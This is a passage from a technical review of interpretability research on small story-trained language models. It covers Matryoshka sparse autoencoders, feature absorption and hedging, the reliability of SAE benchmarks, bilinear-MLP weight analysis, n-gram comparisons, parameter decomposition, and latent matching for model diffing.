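The direction *f* is still part of latent 2, so the reconstruction of "Lily" contains "female". The information is missing only from the list of active latents, which is what researchers read. Ablating latent 1 would also leave "Lily" unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use gender when it chooses a pronoun for Lily.

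The problem gets worse as the dictionary grows because a small SAE has too few latents to give one to a single name. "Lily" and "Sue" were presumably among the first names to get their own latents because they are common in TinyStories. Once most names have one, few are left for the general latent to fire on.

### Training on prefixes of the latent list

Nabeshima's solution was to train the general latents part of the time without the specific ones. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed-length list and adds up the losses for several prefixes of that list:

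loss = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> (‖*x* − *x̂<sub>m</sub>*‖² + sparsity penalty on the first *m* latents),

where *x̂<sub>m</sub>* is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents alone. The idea comes from earlier methods for training vectors whose first few entries are useful without the rest.

In the two-latent example, the prefixes are latent 1 alone and both latents together. With an L1 penalty of *λ* = 0.1, the losses on "Lily" are:

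| Latents available | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Latent 1 only | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| Sum | 1.30 | 2.14 |

Absorption is still slightly better when both latents are available. But when latent 1 is on its own, its failure to fire on "Lily" leaves the whole vector unexplained, and this outweighs the saving.

In the full method, each training step uses ten prefixes. One is always the entire dictionary, since latents near the end of the list would otherwise get very little training. The lengths of the other nine are drawn at random from a Pareto distribution, which makes short prefixes the most common. Reusing calculations between prefixes keeps training time to about 1.5 times that of an ordinary SAE, according to the original version of *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

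Nabeshima also reordered the latents at every step, moving those that contributed most to the reconstruction towards the front, to put important latents in the short prefixes. Nabeshima later rechecked the evidence and wrote in a comment on the post that it no longer seemed to support reordering. Training without reordering gave a slightly better reconstruction and needed simpler code.

If the latents for "female" and "Lily" are next to each other in the list, a random prefix will rarely include one without the other. Nabeshima suspects that absorption can then persist, especially when the general feature appears about as often without the specific one as with it.

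### The toy tree and the story model

The first test used artificial data whose true features were known. Nabeshima arranged the features in a tree, with each child feature appearing only when its parent did, and gave every feature a random direction in 30 dimensions. The directions were all at right angles to each other, so there was no superposition. Both kinds of SAE had exactly as many latents as features.

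As expected, the ordinary SAE's parent latents did not fire when a child feature was present. In the Matryoshka SAE, each latent fired whenever its feature was present. The post originally described this as a complete success, but Nabeshima later added that it holds for most training runs. In the others, a few latents, usually just one, got stuck in a bad state.

For the test on TinyModel, Nabeshima used ordinary SAEs of six sizes, from 30 to 10,000 latents, as references. Nabeshima then trained ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 15, 30 or 60 at the same locations in the model, using 100 million tokens, about a third of TinyStories.

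At an L0 of 30, the Matryoshka SAE had a latent whose activations correlated at 0.98 with the "female words" latent from the 300-latent SAE. It also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", so the specific concepts had not replaced the general one. Nabeshima still found some apparent cases of absorption, but they seemed rarer than in the ordinary SAE.

To go beyond one example, Nabeshima matched every reference latent to the latent in the large SAE that correlated with it most, and averaged those correlations. For the smaller reference SAEs, the Matryoshka SAEs scored higher at most locations, but not on the output of the first attention layer or on the residual stream before the first layer. Before the first layer, the residual stream contains little more than the current token's own vector, so perhaps there are fewer general concepts to lose.

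This comparison favours the Matryoshka design because the first latents in its list are trained to work as a small SAE, so we would expect them to resemble the latents of one. The averages show that the method keeps the concepts that small SAEs find, but not that TinyModel uses those concepts. Testing that would require an intervention, such as ablating the "female words" latent after "Lily" and measuring whether "she" becomes less likely relative to "he".

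At the same L0, though, the Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than ordinary SAEs of the same size, often about as well as one 0.4 times as large. Nabeshima points out that this comparison is biased, because absorption itself lowers L0. In the example above, an SAE without absorption needs 120 activations and one with absorption needs 100, so any method that removes absorption will look less efficient. The weaker activations of Matryoshka latents were also sometimes harder to interpret, a problem that this bias does less to explain.

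Nabeshima built the toy tree to produce absorption, so it could only show that the method works if a model's features are arranged in that way. TinyModel was trained only to predict stories, and nobody put a "female words" feature into it, but the gaps still appeared, and anyone can see them by reading sentences about Lily and Sue. The experiment also needed 72 SAEs before the main comparison, to cover three kinds of activation in four layers at six sizes, which would be a much bigger undertaking on a larger model.

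### The same method on Gemma

Bussmann and others had also developed Matryoshka SAEs independently, under the same name, on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. They published their results in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* a week after Nabeshima's post. The method would probably have reached larger models without TinyModel, but two independent successes on such different models are better evidence that it works than one.

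The two projects then merged, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bussmann, Nabeshima and two colleagues, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. For Gemma, it used five fixed prefixes, of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, instead of random ones. Fixed prefixes did slightly better on some tests and are simpler to use when training runs on several processors. The paper enforced sparsity with BatchTopK instead of a penalty.

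To measure absorption, Bussmann and colleagues used the first letters of words, a concept with a known correct answer. They trained a classifier on Gemma's activations to detect, for example, words starting with "E", and found the latents that matched it. They then counted how often those latents failed to fire on such a word while a latent for that specific word fired instead. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

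| | Matryoshka | Ordinary BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Absorption fell substantially, with a small loss of accuracy. At higher L0s, splicing the two kinds of reconstruction into Gemma raised its prediction loss by similar amounts. AutoInterp scores were also similar, so reducing absorption does not necessarily make the average latent easier to describe. Training took about 50 percent longer, as it had on TinyModel.

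Using three prefixes instead of five harmed Gemma's predictions less but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly compared with five, but made predictions and AutoInterp scores clearly worse.

The method had no clear advantage on a small model trained only on chess games, where researchers can check latents against the state of the board. It did slightly worse than other designs at high L0, when many latents are active at once. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that this is partly because 150 active latents are a lot for a model with a width of only 512. Many story models have a width of 512 or less.

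Google DeepMind (2025) has since used the method at a much larger scale in Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The December 2025 announcement lists Matryoshka training as one of the main techniques. The dictionaries have between 16,000 and 1 million latents, and absorption would be a serious concern at these sizes without Matryoshka training.

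McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also used the order of the latents when they built the crosscoders and other multi-layer dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2*. They started from the first latents of each single-layer SAE and skipped those too similar to latents they had already chosen from earlier layers. But their evaluations of the dictionaries don't measure absorption, and they list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with the splitting of general features.

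Other researchers now use these dictionaries or train similar ones. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 for much of its study of SAE instability, and *CFM* (2026) trains a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 latents on a vision model.

### Hedging

The main criticism of Matryoshka SAEs began in the comments on Nabeshima's post. One commenter noticed that in the toy tree, the parent latents' directions contained small amounts of their children's directions, which contradicted the method's assumption that a small SAE learns clean general features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) analyzed this problem in detail.

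In the "Lily" example, suppose that an SAE has only one latent and that a fifth of the female words are "Lily". If the latent points along *f*, it reconstructs every other female word perfectly but misses *g* on "Lily", for an average squared error of 0.20. If it points along *f* + 0.24*g*, it reconstructs no word perfectly, but the average error falls to 0.15. Minimising the error therefore mixes some "Lily" into the general latent. When *Feature Hedging* trained a single-latent SAE on two features with these proportions, the specific feature's share was about a quarter of the general one's.

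The paper calls this mixing "hedging". It is caused by the reconstruction error and gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows, because it comes from the sparsity penalty instead. Each short prefix of a Matryoshka SAE acts as a small dictionary, so the method reduces absorption but increases hedging.

Nabeshima's story-model test could not have detected this flaw. The 300-latent reference SAE is also small, so its "female words" latent probably includes part of the "Lily" and "Sue" features too. The correlation of 0.98 between the two latents would be just as high if both had the flaw.

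Whether it is a flaw depends on what an SAE should find. A reply in the same discussion suggests thinking of the activations as clusters, one for each child and one for the parent alone. A latent meaning "any of these clusters" would reasonably point towards their middle, and so include a little of each child. The commenter answered that an SAE should recover the true features, at least in a toy model where they are known. Nobody knows whether "female" is a separate direction in TinyModel or only what a group of similar word vectors has in common, so it can't be used to settle the disagreement.

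*Feature Hedging* proposes giving the short prefixes less weight in the loss so that hedging and absorption can partly cancel. Hedging adds a positive amount of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative amount. In a toy model with one parent and three children, giving the short prefix a weight of 0.25 produced almost perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, the best results on several tests came from giving each prefix 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. With five prefixes, the smallest counts about a third as much as the full dictionary. According to the paper, a single set of weights probably won't work for every feature.

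Bussmann and colleagues had tried a similar scheme, weighting prefixes by the number of latents each one added. This did less damage to Gemma's predictions but increased absorption, so they kept equal weights.

### How far to trust the comparisons

The choice of weights depends on unreliable benchmarks. Two of them, TPP and SCR, ablate the latents linked to a concept and measure how this affects classifiers for that concept and others. Matryoshka SAEs had clearly beaten every other design on both. But Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that with 500 latents ablated, scores on both tests fell as an SAE received more training. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use either test to evaluate SAEs.

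This removes two of the method's clearest wins on Gemma and part of the case for the 0.75 weighting, which did well on TPP. *Feature Hedging* trained ten SAEs for each setting, which reduces random noise but doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Chanin's audit did not cover the absorption measure, so the fall from 0.49 to 0.05 stands, though it comes from one rather unusual concept, the spelling of words.

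The audit also compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of levels. On several benchmarks, the best-scoring version was different for each of three random starts, so a single run of each version can't show which is best.

Tests on artificial data give some independent support for the method. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared five SAE designs on activations generated from 16,384 known features, many of them in hierarchies. Matryoshka SAEs matched the known features best but reconstructed the activations poorly, while the matching-pursuit SAEs described earlier did the opposite. The Matryoshka latents were still worse detectors than classifiers trained on the correct labels, scoring about 0.88 compared with 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

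*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the view that the Matryoshka method leaves some SAE failures unresolved, and tries to make the latents less redundant and more stable. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) keeps the dictionary flat and disrupts patterns of words occurring together in the training text. It reports less absorption on both Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

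## Reading computations directly from the weights

A sparse dictionary lists the features present on each token, but not how the model computed them. That computation is in the weights, which stay the same for every input. An explanation taken from the weights would therefore also cover texts that nobody has tested. In most models, the MLP's activation function makes such an explanation very hard to get.

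Consider a neuron that reads three features, each either 0 or 1:

activation = ReLU(0.6 × "not" + 0.6 × "bad" − 0.5 × "exciting" − 0.8).

"Not" alone does not activate the neuron, because 0.6 − 0.8 is negative. If "bad" is also present, the activation is 0.4. Adding "exciting" brings it back to zero. The effect of the 0.6 weight on "not" therefore depends on every other input, and a real neuron has hundreds. Researchers usually deal with this by running texts through the model and recording what happens, which limits their conclusions to similar texts.

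Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed the architecture instead. In a SwiGLU layer, each neuron multiplies two values, one of which has already passed through a nonlinear function. A bilinear MLP omits that function, so its inputs interact only in pairs, and a table can list the strength of each interaction.

### The interaction matrix

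A bilinear MLP has two input matrices, *W* and *V*, and computes

*g*(*x*) = (*Wx*) ⊙ (*Vx*),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If *w<sub>a</sub>* and *v<sub>a</sub>* are the rows of *W* and *V* that belong to neuron *a*, the neuron's activation is

*g<sub>a</sub>* = (*w<sub>a</sub>* · *x*)(*v<sub>a</sub>* · *x*) = *x*ᵀ(*w<sub>a</sub>v<sub>a</sub>*ᵀ)*x*.

The square matrix *w<sub>a</sub>v<sub>a</sub>*ᵀ is the neuron's interaction matrix. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the amount that the product *x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub>* adds to the activation. Since nothing nonlinear follows, interaction matrices for different neurons simply add up. To study one output direction *u*, such as the direction that promotes the word "good", a researcher weights each neuron's matrix by how far its output vector *p<sub>a</sub>* points along *u*:

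*Q* = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> (*u* · *p<sub>a</sub>*) *w<sub>a</sub>v<sub>a</sub>*ᵀ.

The MLP's output along *u* is then exactly *x*ᵀ*Qx* for every *x*, where *x* is the normalised vector if the model uses layer normalisation. The researcher normally picks a direction first because the full set of tables is large. An MLP with a width of 512 and 2,048 neurons has 3.1 million weights, but the tables for all 512 output directions would hold 134 million numbers.

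About half of each table is redundant because entries such as *q*<sub>12</sub> and *q*<sub>21</sub> both multiply *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, so only their sum affects the output. Replacing both entries in every such pair with their average gives the symmetric part of the matrix, (*Q* + *Q*ᵀ)/2. The remainder, (*Q* − *Q*ᵀ)/2, contributes nothing for any *x* because entries mirrored across the diagonal cancel.

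A symmetric matrix has a convenient property: it splits into perpendicular directions *e<sub>i</sub>* of length 1, its eigenvectors, each with a number *λ<sub>i</sub>*, its eigenvalue. The output becomes

*x*ᵀ*Qx* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *λ<sub>i</sub>* (*e<sub>i</sub>* · *x*)².

Each eigenvector now contributes independently of the others. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a researcher can study the corresponding eigenvectors and ignore the rest.

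Suppose that a layer has two inputs and one neuron. The first input, *x*<sub>1</sub>, is 1 when the current token is a negation. The second, *x*<sub>2</sub>, is 1 when the model expects a bad word next and −1 when it expects a good one. Let *w* = (2, 0) and *v* = (0, 1). Then *wv*ᵀ and its symmetric part are

| | *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | | | *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
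| *x*<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 2 | → | *x*<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 0 | | *x*<sub>2</sub> | 1 | 0 |

The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1. The output is ½(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)² − ½(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)²:

| Situation | Input | First term | Second term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation only | (1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
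| Bad word expected | (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Negation, bad word expected | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Negation, good word expected | (1, −1) | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Neither input does anything alone. Together they produce a strong positive or negative output, depending on which kind of word the model expected.

Because of the squares, an input and its exact opposite give the same output, so an eigenvector responds to both a pattern and its reverse. In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) predicted that eigenvectors in language models would often be polysemantic. Most features are absent on any given token, so one eigenvector can combine several that rarely occur together.

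Pearce, Dooms and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier that had to answer "true" if a picture resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. They found one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector alone was enough to do the task. This is good evidence that the method can recover a known rule. But a single squared term naturally computes this kind of rule, which accepts a pattern or its reverse, and the computations needed for language are unlikely to fit that form as well.

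### The negation circuit

Pearce and colleagues used a six-layer bilinear model with 33 million parameters, trained on a cleaned copy of TinyStories. In a one-layer model, the output directions to study are those of the vocabulary's tokens. A middle layer mostly prepares information for later layers, so the researchers took its directions from SAEs with 2,048 latents, trained on the inputs and outputs of the MLPs.

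Two output latents in layer 4 fire on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One promotes words like "good", "safe" and "nice", and the other promotes "bad", "hurt" and "sad". Pearce and colleagues call them the not-good and not-bad latents, after the phrases they help complete. Their directions are almost exactly opposite, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. The layer seems to have a single axis running from good to bad, which the SAE needs two latents to describe because a latent's activation can't be negative.

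To find out what drives the not-good latent, they rewrote its interaction matrix so that rows and columns stood for input latents. The strongest positive entries paired a latent for negation with one that promotes bad words. Neither kind interacted noticeably with itself, so the circuit needs both, as in the two-input example. A latent that promotes good words interacted with negation in the opposite direction. The layer therefore shifts the prediction towards a good word when the current token is "not" and the story so far makes a bad word likely.

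The eigenvalues also fit this account, with one large positive value (0.62) and one large negative value (−0.66) standing out from the rest. Pearce and colleagues predicted the latent's activation from the two corresponding eigenvectors alone. The predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the real activation, or 0.76 on tokens where the latent was active. Squaring these correlations shows that two directions out of 512 explain 44 percent of the variation overall and 58 percent on those tokens, so the account of the circuit, though clear, omits a good deal.

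They also write that they "cherry-pick" this circuit. It shows that at least one readable computation exists in the weights of a story model, but not how common such computations are. The evidence is also a correlation, not the result of an intervention. A direct test would subtract the two eigenvector terms from the layer's output and check whether "good" becomes less likely after "not" while other predictions stay the same. The circuit also begins partway through the computation, since attention and earlier layers must already have brought the expectation of a bad word to the token "not".

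### How well a few eigenvectors predict other latents

Pearce and colleagues also approximated many output latents in the story model and in two bilinear models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. The average correlation was around 0.65 with one eigenvector per latent, and most latents had correlations above 0.75 with two. The low-rank pattern thus extends beyond the hand-picked negation circuit and beyond models trained on children's stories.

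These correlations cover only tokens on which the latent was active, so they measure how well the approximation predicts the strength of an active latent, not whether it predicts when the latent turns on. The paper notes that correlations on inactive tokens are generally lower and attributes this to noise. But predicting when a latent turns on is at least as important for understanding what it responds to.

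The result also depends heavily on how long the SAE trains. In the larger web model, Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs at the same location, each for twice as long as the one before:

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Average correlation, two eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The usual checks barely changed, while the correlation more than tripled. One explanation is that a briefly trained SAE finds directions that reconstruct the activations well enough but don't match anything the MLP computes in a simple way. If so, the weights can reveal problems with an SAE that its reconstruction error misses, and a poor low-rank approximation may be due to the SAE rather than the model.

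Relying on an SAE weakens the claim that this method reads a computation from the weights alone. The weights determine exactly how the layer transforms its input, but the directions are chosen using an SAE trained on text. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that eigenvectors must be perpendicular, even if the model's features are not. When many eigenvalues are large, the eigenvectors may be mixtures of the features that the layer uses.

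The method doesn't extend easily to several layers either. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues repeated the decomposition backwards through a two-layer image model, treating each eigenvector as an output direction for the previous layer. The number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth, so six layers of width 512 would produce about 18 quadrillion for a single output token, even without attention heads.

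### The cost of bilinear layers

A readable layer is of little use if it makes the model much worse. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer story models of about 30 million parameters with three kinds of MLP. ReGLU is like SwiGLU but uses a ReLU as its nonlinear function. The final losses were:

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
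| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The SwiGLU model needed 6 percent fewer passes through the data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but each pass took longer, so the difference disappeared when training time was equal. Even the larger gap, 0.016, is slightly smaller than the 0.02 by which Eldan and Li's models got worse with four layers instead of twelve. The bilinear model's disadvantage is negligible for a story model, which a researcher can retrain in hours.

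Larger models are harder to study this way because their developers have already trained them with other kinds of layers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that gated layers with a nonlinear function remain the default in deployed models, and concludes that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues had found a partial way around this by gradually removing the nonlinear function from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while continuing to train it. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the change. But an explanation of the converted model may not be true of the original, since the extra training may have rearranged the computation.

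Attention also contains a nonlinear step, the softmax that makes the attention weights add up to one. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, replace it with a product of two linear attention patterns, so that the whole model consists of multiplications and additions. They can then calculate from the weights how similar two models are as functions, even if the neurons are in a different order or the work is divided differently between layers. In one test, they trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9, and comparing weights detected the change when comparing outputs on normal pictures did not. Their language experiment used a two-layer model trained on the Pile, not a story model.

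### Comparing TinyStories and SimpleStories through the weights

A bilinear layer also lets researchers see what a model has learned from a corpus without running any text through the model. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* trains two one-layer bilinear models with 8 million parameters each, one on TinyStories and one on SimpleStories. Because the models have only one layer, the output directions are those of the tokens themselves, so no SAE is needed.

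The team simplified further by ignoring attention, so that the MLP receives only the current token's vector, *t<sub>i</sub>*, which can interact only with itself. The MLP's contribution to each possible next token *o* is then the number *t<sub>i</sub>*ᵀ*Q<sub>o</sub>t<sub>i</sub>*, where *Q<sub>o</sub>* is the interaction matrix for *o*. The team calculated this number for every pair of tokens, which gave a table of about 10 million entries showing which tokens the MLP promotes after which others. Most entries followed a bell curve, with a long tail of unusually large ones. They sorted the 10,000 largest into pairs of whole words, pieces of a single word, and everything else.

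Pieces of a word dominated in both models. Some of the strongest entries were:

| TinyStories model | Rank | SimpleStories model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| start of story → "once" | 0 | "anx" → "iety" | 0 |
| "prov" → "ided" | 1 | "ripp" → "led" | 1 |
| "ran" → "to" | 6 | "cur" → "led" | 4 |
| "yaw" → "ned" | 14 | "complet" → "ely" | 12 |
| "€" → quotation mark | 71 | "want" → "to" | 84 |

In the TinyStories model, word pairs made up about a tenth of the top 100 entries, and "once" → "upon" was at rank 70 (counting from zero). In the SimpleStories model, "want" → "to" was the only word pair in the top 100. Stray characters such as "€" and "œ" accounted for 6 to 10 percent of the outliers in the TinyStories model.

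Some of the strongest connections in the TinyStories model's MLP reproduce a stock opening or a data error, so the faults of a corpus show up directly in a model's weights.

The paper's abstract also reports improved interpretability, which this comparison does not establish. A connection from "ran" to "to" is no harder to read than one from "anx" to "iety", and if anything is easier, since the second exists only because the tokenizer splits "anxiety". The team did not measure how accurately people or language models could describe parts of the two models, or whether one had smaller circuits. It trained one model per corpus and left out attention, the main mechanism for connecting distant words. Cleaning TinyStories would remove the stray characters without a new corpus. The team concedes that nothing yet replaces researchers' subjective judgement of how easy a model is to work with.

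### Large weights that do nothing useful

Ranking connections by size assumes that large ones matter. Turner, Wu and Batson tested this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). Their one-layer model has 2.9 million parameters and an ordinary ReLU MLP, and was trained on general English text and code. They calculated the direct connection from every token to every possible next token, as well as connections through attention and through a transcoder's latents.

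The largest direct connection from the token "IN" promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse. The likely cause is superposition. The model has to fit 4,096 tokens into a residual stream of 256 numbers, so their directions overlap, and a useful connection between two tokens creates unwanted connections between other tokens. Training doesn't remove these because other parts of the model usually outweigh them.

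Turner and colleagues therefore scored connections by how much removing them changed the model's predictions. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01. But writing out every connection had expanded the one-layer model to 331 million weights, about a hundred times its original size. Tens of millions of these still helped, so even after this pruning the model was far too complicated for a person to read in full.

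The SimpleStories team ranked the entries in its table by size alone, so some of the outliers may also have little effect on predictions. Entries such as "once" → "upon" are clearly useful, but ranking them all by that effect instead could change the proportions of word pairs and word pieces.

### How many predictions phrase counts can match

The prominence of "once upon" suggests that story models may do much of their prediction by reproducing common phrases. An n-gram rule predicts text this way, by looking up the last few tokens in the training data and counting what came next. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how often such rules agree with a transformer trained on TinyStories.

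Nguyen's rules use up to seven of the preceding tokens. For each token, a rule can keep it, drop it or allow any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed exactly those words, and another counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog". This gives 378 different rules. For every prediction in 100 new stories, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, and checked whether both had the same top choice. For comparison, a single fixed rule always used the longest run of preceding tokens that occurred in the training data:

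| Most tokens used | Best rule for each prediction | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 54.3% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 78.0% | 56.7% |

Choosing the closest rule in a slightly different way raised the 78 percent to 79. Both figures overstate how much of the model's behaviour the rules account for, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's answer, and with 378 rules, one will sometimes agree by luck. The fixed rule's 57 percent is a fairer estimate of how often simple phrase counting is enough. For another fifth of predictions, some rule agrees with the model, but the model has to do something equivalent to selecting that rule. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation.

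Agreement on the top choice also doesn't measure differences in the other probabilities. The average distance from the model's predictions was 0.27 for the best rules and 0.47 for the fixed rule, on a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap.

A fixed rule and a model may make the same prediction using different information. In the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the last seven words come after "hungry". If "eat" usually follows "looking for something to" in the training stories, a rule based on only those seven words can predict "eat" without using Jack's hunger. Yet Korznikov and colleagues found that suppressing a hunger neuron in their model sharply lowered the probability of "eat". Researchers who want to study more than phrase completion should therefore choose prompts on which the fixed rule gives the wrong answer.

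Nguyen's model has 160 million parameters, more than twice as many as the largest story models. The agreement hardly changed in versions with 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters, so size may not matter much, but it is uncertain whether the same holds for models with a few million parameters.

Phrase counts can also predict the weights themselves, at least early in training. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, studied transformers without MLPs. They proved that after *s* training steps with learning rate *η*, starting from very small weights, the output weight from token *i* to token *j* is approximately

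*sη* × (share of token pairs that are *i* followed by *j* − share of tokens that are *i* / vocabulary size).

The weight is largest for pairs that occur often. Formulas for the other matrices combine these counts with two more statistics: which words tend to appear earlier in the same text, and which words are interchangeable because they follow similar words. In a three-layer model trained on TinyStories, the learned weights closely matched the formulas, even beyond the early stage that the proof covers.

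For three layers, the proof applies only while *sη* is below about 0.03. The model's residual stream is also as wide as its vocabulary, so each token has its own dimension and the overlaps that Turner and colleagues found can't arise from the token vectors. The top entry in the SimpleStories table was "anx" → "iety", which must be much rarer than pairs like "in the". The SimpleStories model has a different design, but the contrast suggests that raw frequency is a poor guide to the strongest connections in a fully trained MLP.

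### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for structure in the weights of ordinary models, without replacing their activation functions. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

*W* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub>ᵀ + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>ᵀ + … ,

where each piece reads one direction, *b*, from its input and writes one direction, *a*, to its output. There are endlessly many ways to do this. The method searches for one in which the model needs only a few pieces on any given token, in the hope that each piece then does one identifiable job.

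The hard part is deciding which pieces the model needs. If one piece raises the score of "cat" by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unnecessary pieces together would wrongly count both as unnecessary. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the May 2026 decomposition of a full language model, therefore requires that removing the supposedly unnecessary pieces in any combination, fully or partially, preserve the output. There are too many combinations to try them all, so during training an algorithm searches for the ones that change the output most.

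The team decomposed the 67-million-parameter model described earlier, which was trained on the Pile rather than stories. The decomposition worked on attention as well as MLPs, and found pieces that span several attention heads. These pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder latents, and the decomposition was less prone to splitting one feature into many. The team also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons, which is stronger evidence for the decomposition than a readable description. However, the count of roughly 10,000 pieces in use is generous, because the October version of the paper includes any piece with an average importance above one in a million.

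A decomposition can also be limited to a few texts. Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and Tiger Woods playing golf, and found 96 active pieces. Removing the direction for Woods made "golf" much less likely after his name, but the model could still name Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. Using so few texts means the search takes less compute, but it leaves most of the model unexplained.

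The main example for story models is *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, which analysed one attention block of TinyStories-8M. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey calculated how small changes to the block's weights would move the model's prediction for one text towards or away from its prediction for another. They then learned 100 directions of weight change, called subnetworks, so that about ten could approximately reconstruct each result. The reconstruction error was 40 percent, and they suggest that 100 subnetworks may have been too few.

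They show ten subnetworks, which they describe as cherry-picked. One affects the prediction of "you" after "Thank", and others affect "a" after "Once upon" and "head" after "shook his". A few depend on more context, such as one affecting which character's name follows "Lily and". Many of the ten look like the phrase completions that n-gram rules already cover. This may be partly because of the block they chose. They wanted a middle layer, to avoid subnetworks that line up with the next token, but used block 7 of an eight-block model.

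Chrisman and colleagues also list the top texts for all 100 subnetworks and consider most of the subnetworks interpretable, but they did not score any descriptions. On their artificial models, they moved the weights along one subnetwork and confirmed that this mainly changed the relevant outputs. The same experiment on the story model would show whether the "Thank you" subnetwork affects anything besides thanks.

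## Comparing features across training stages and models

A developer who fine-tunes a model, meaning trains it further on new text, may want to know which features appeared, disappeared or changed meaning. The same question arises for two checkpoints from one training run. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing, after the tools that list the differences between two versions of a program. It may be easier than explaining a whole model, because fine-tuning uses far less compute than the original training and so probably changes the model less.

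### Matching latents from separate dictionaries

One way to compare two versions of a model is to train an SAE on each and compare the latents. The latents must first be matched, because their order in an SAE is arbitrary, and many may have no counterpart even if the model hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random initialization. Only 30 percent of the latents recurred, and a researcher could mistake the other 92,000 or so for changes in the model.

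The problem looks much smaller in one story model. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the one-layer TinyStories-1L-21M. When they paired latents by direction, every latent had its own partner, and the average cosine similarity was 0.9. They also scored how well the paired directions line up after a linear transformation, where 1 is a perfect match. The story model's SAEs scored 0.73 to 0.80 at first, and 0.94 after the team removed latents for full stops and padding. Two SAEs on Pythia-70M averaged only 0.376 when the team compared the same layers.

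This gap may come from differences in SAE type and model depth rather than from the stories. Both pairs of SAEs were trained on 100 to 125 million tokens, but the story model's SAEs used an L1 penalty and Pythia's used TopK. Paulo and Belrose found that L1 SAEs were more stable across random initializations than TopK SAEs. Pythia-70M also has six layers, while the story model has one.

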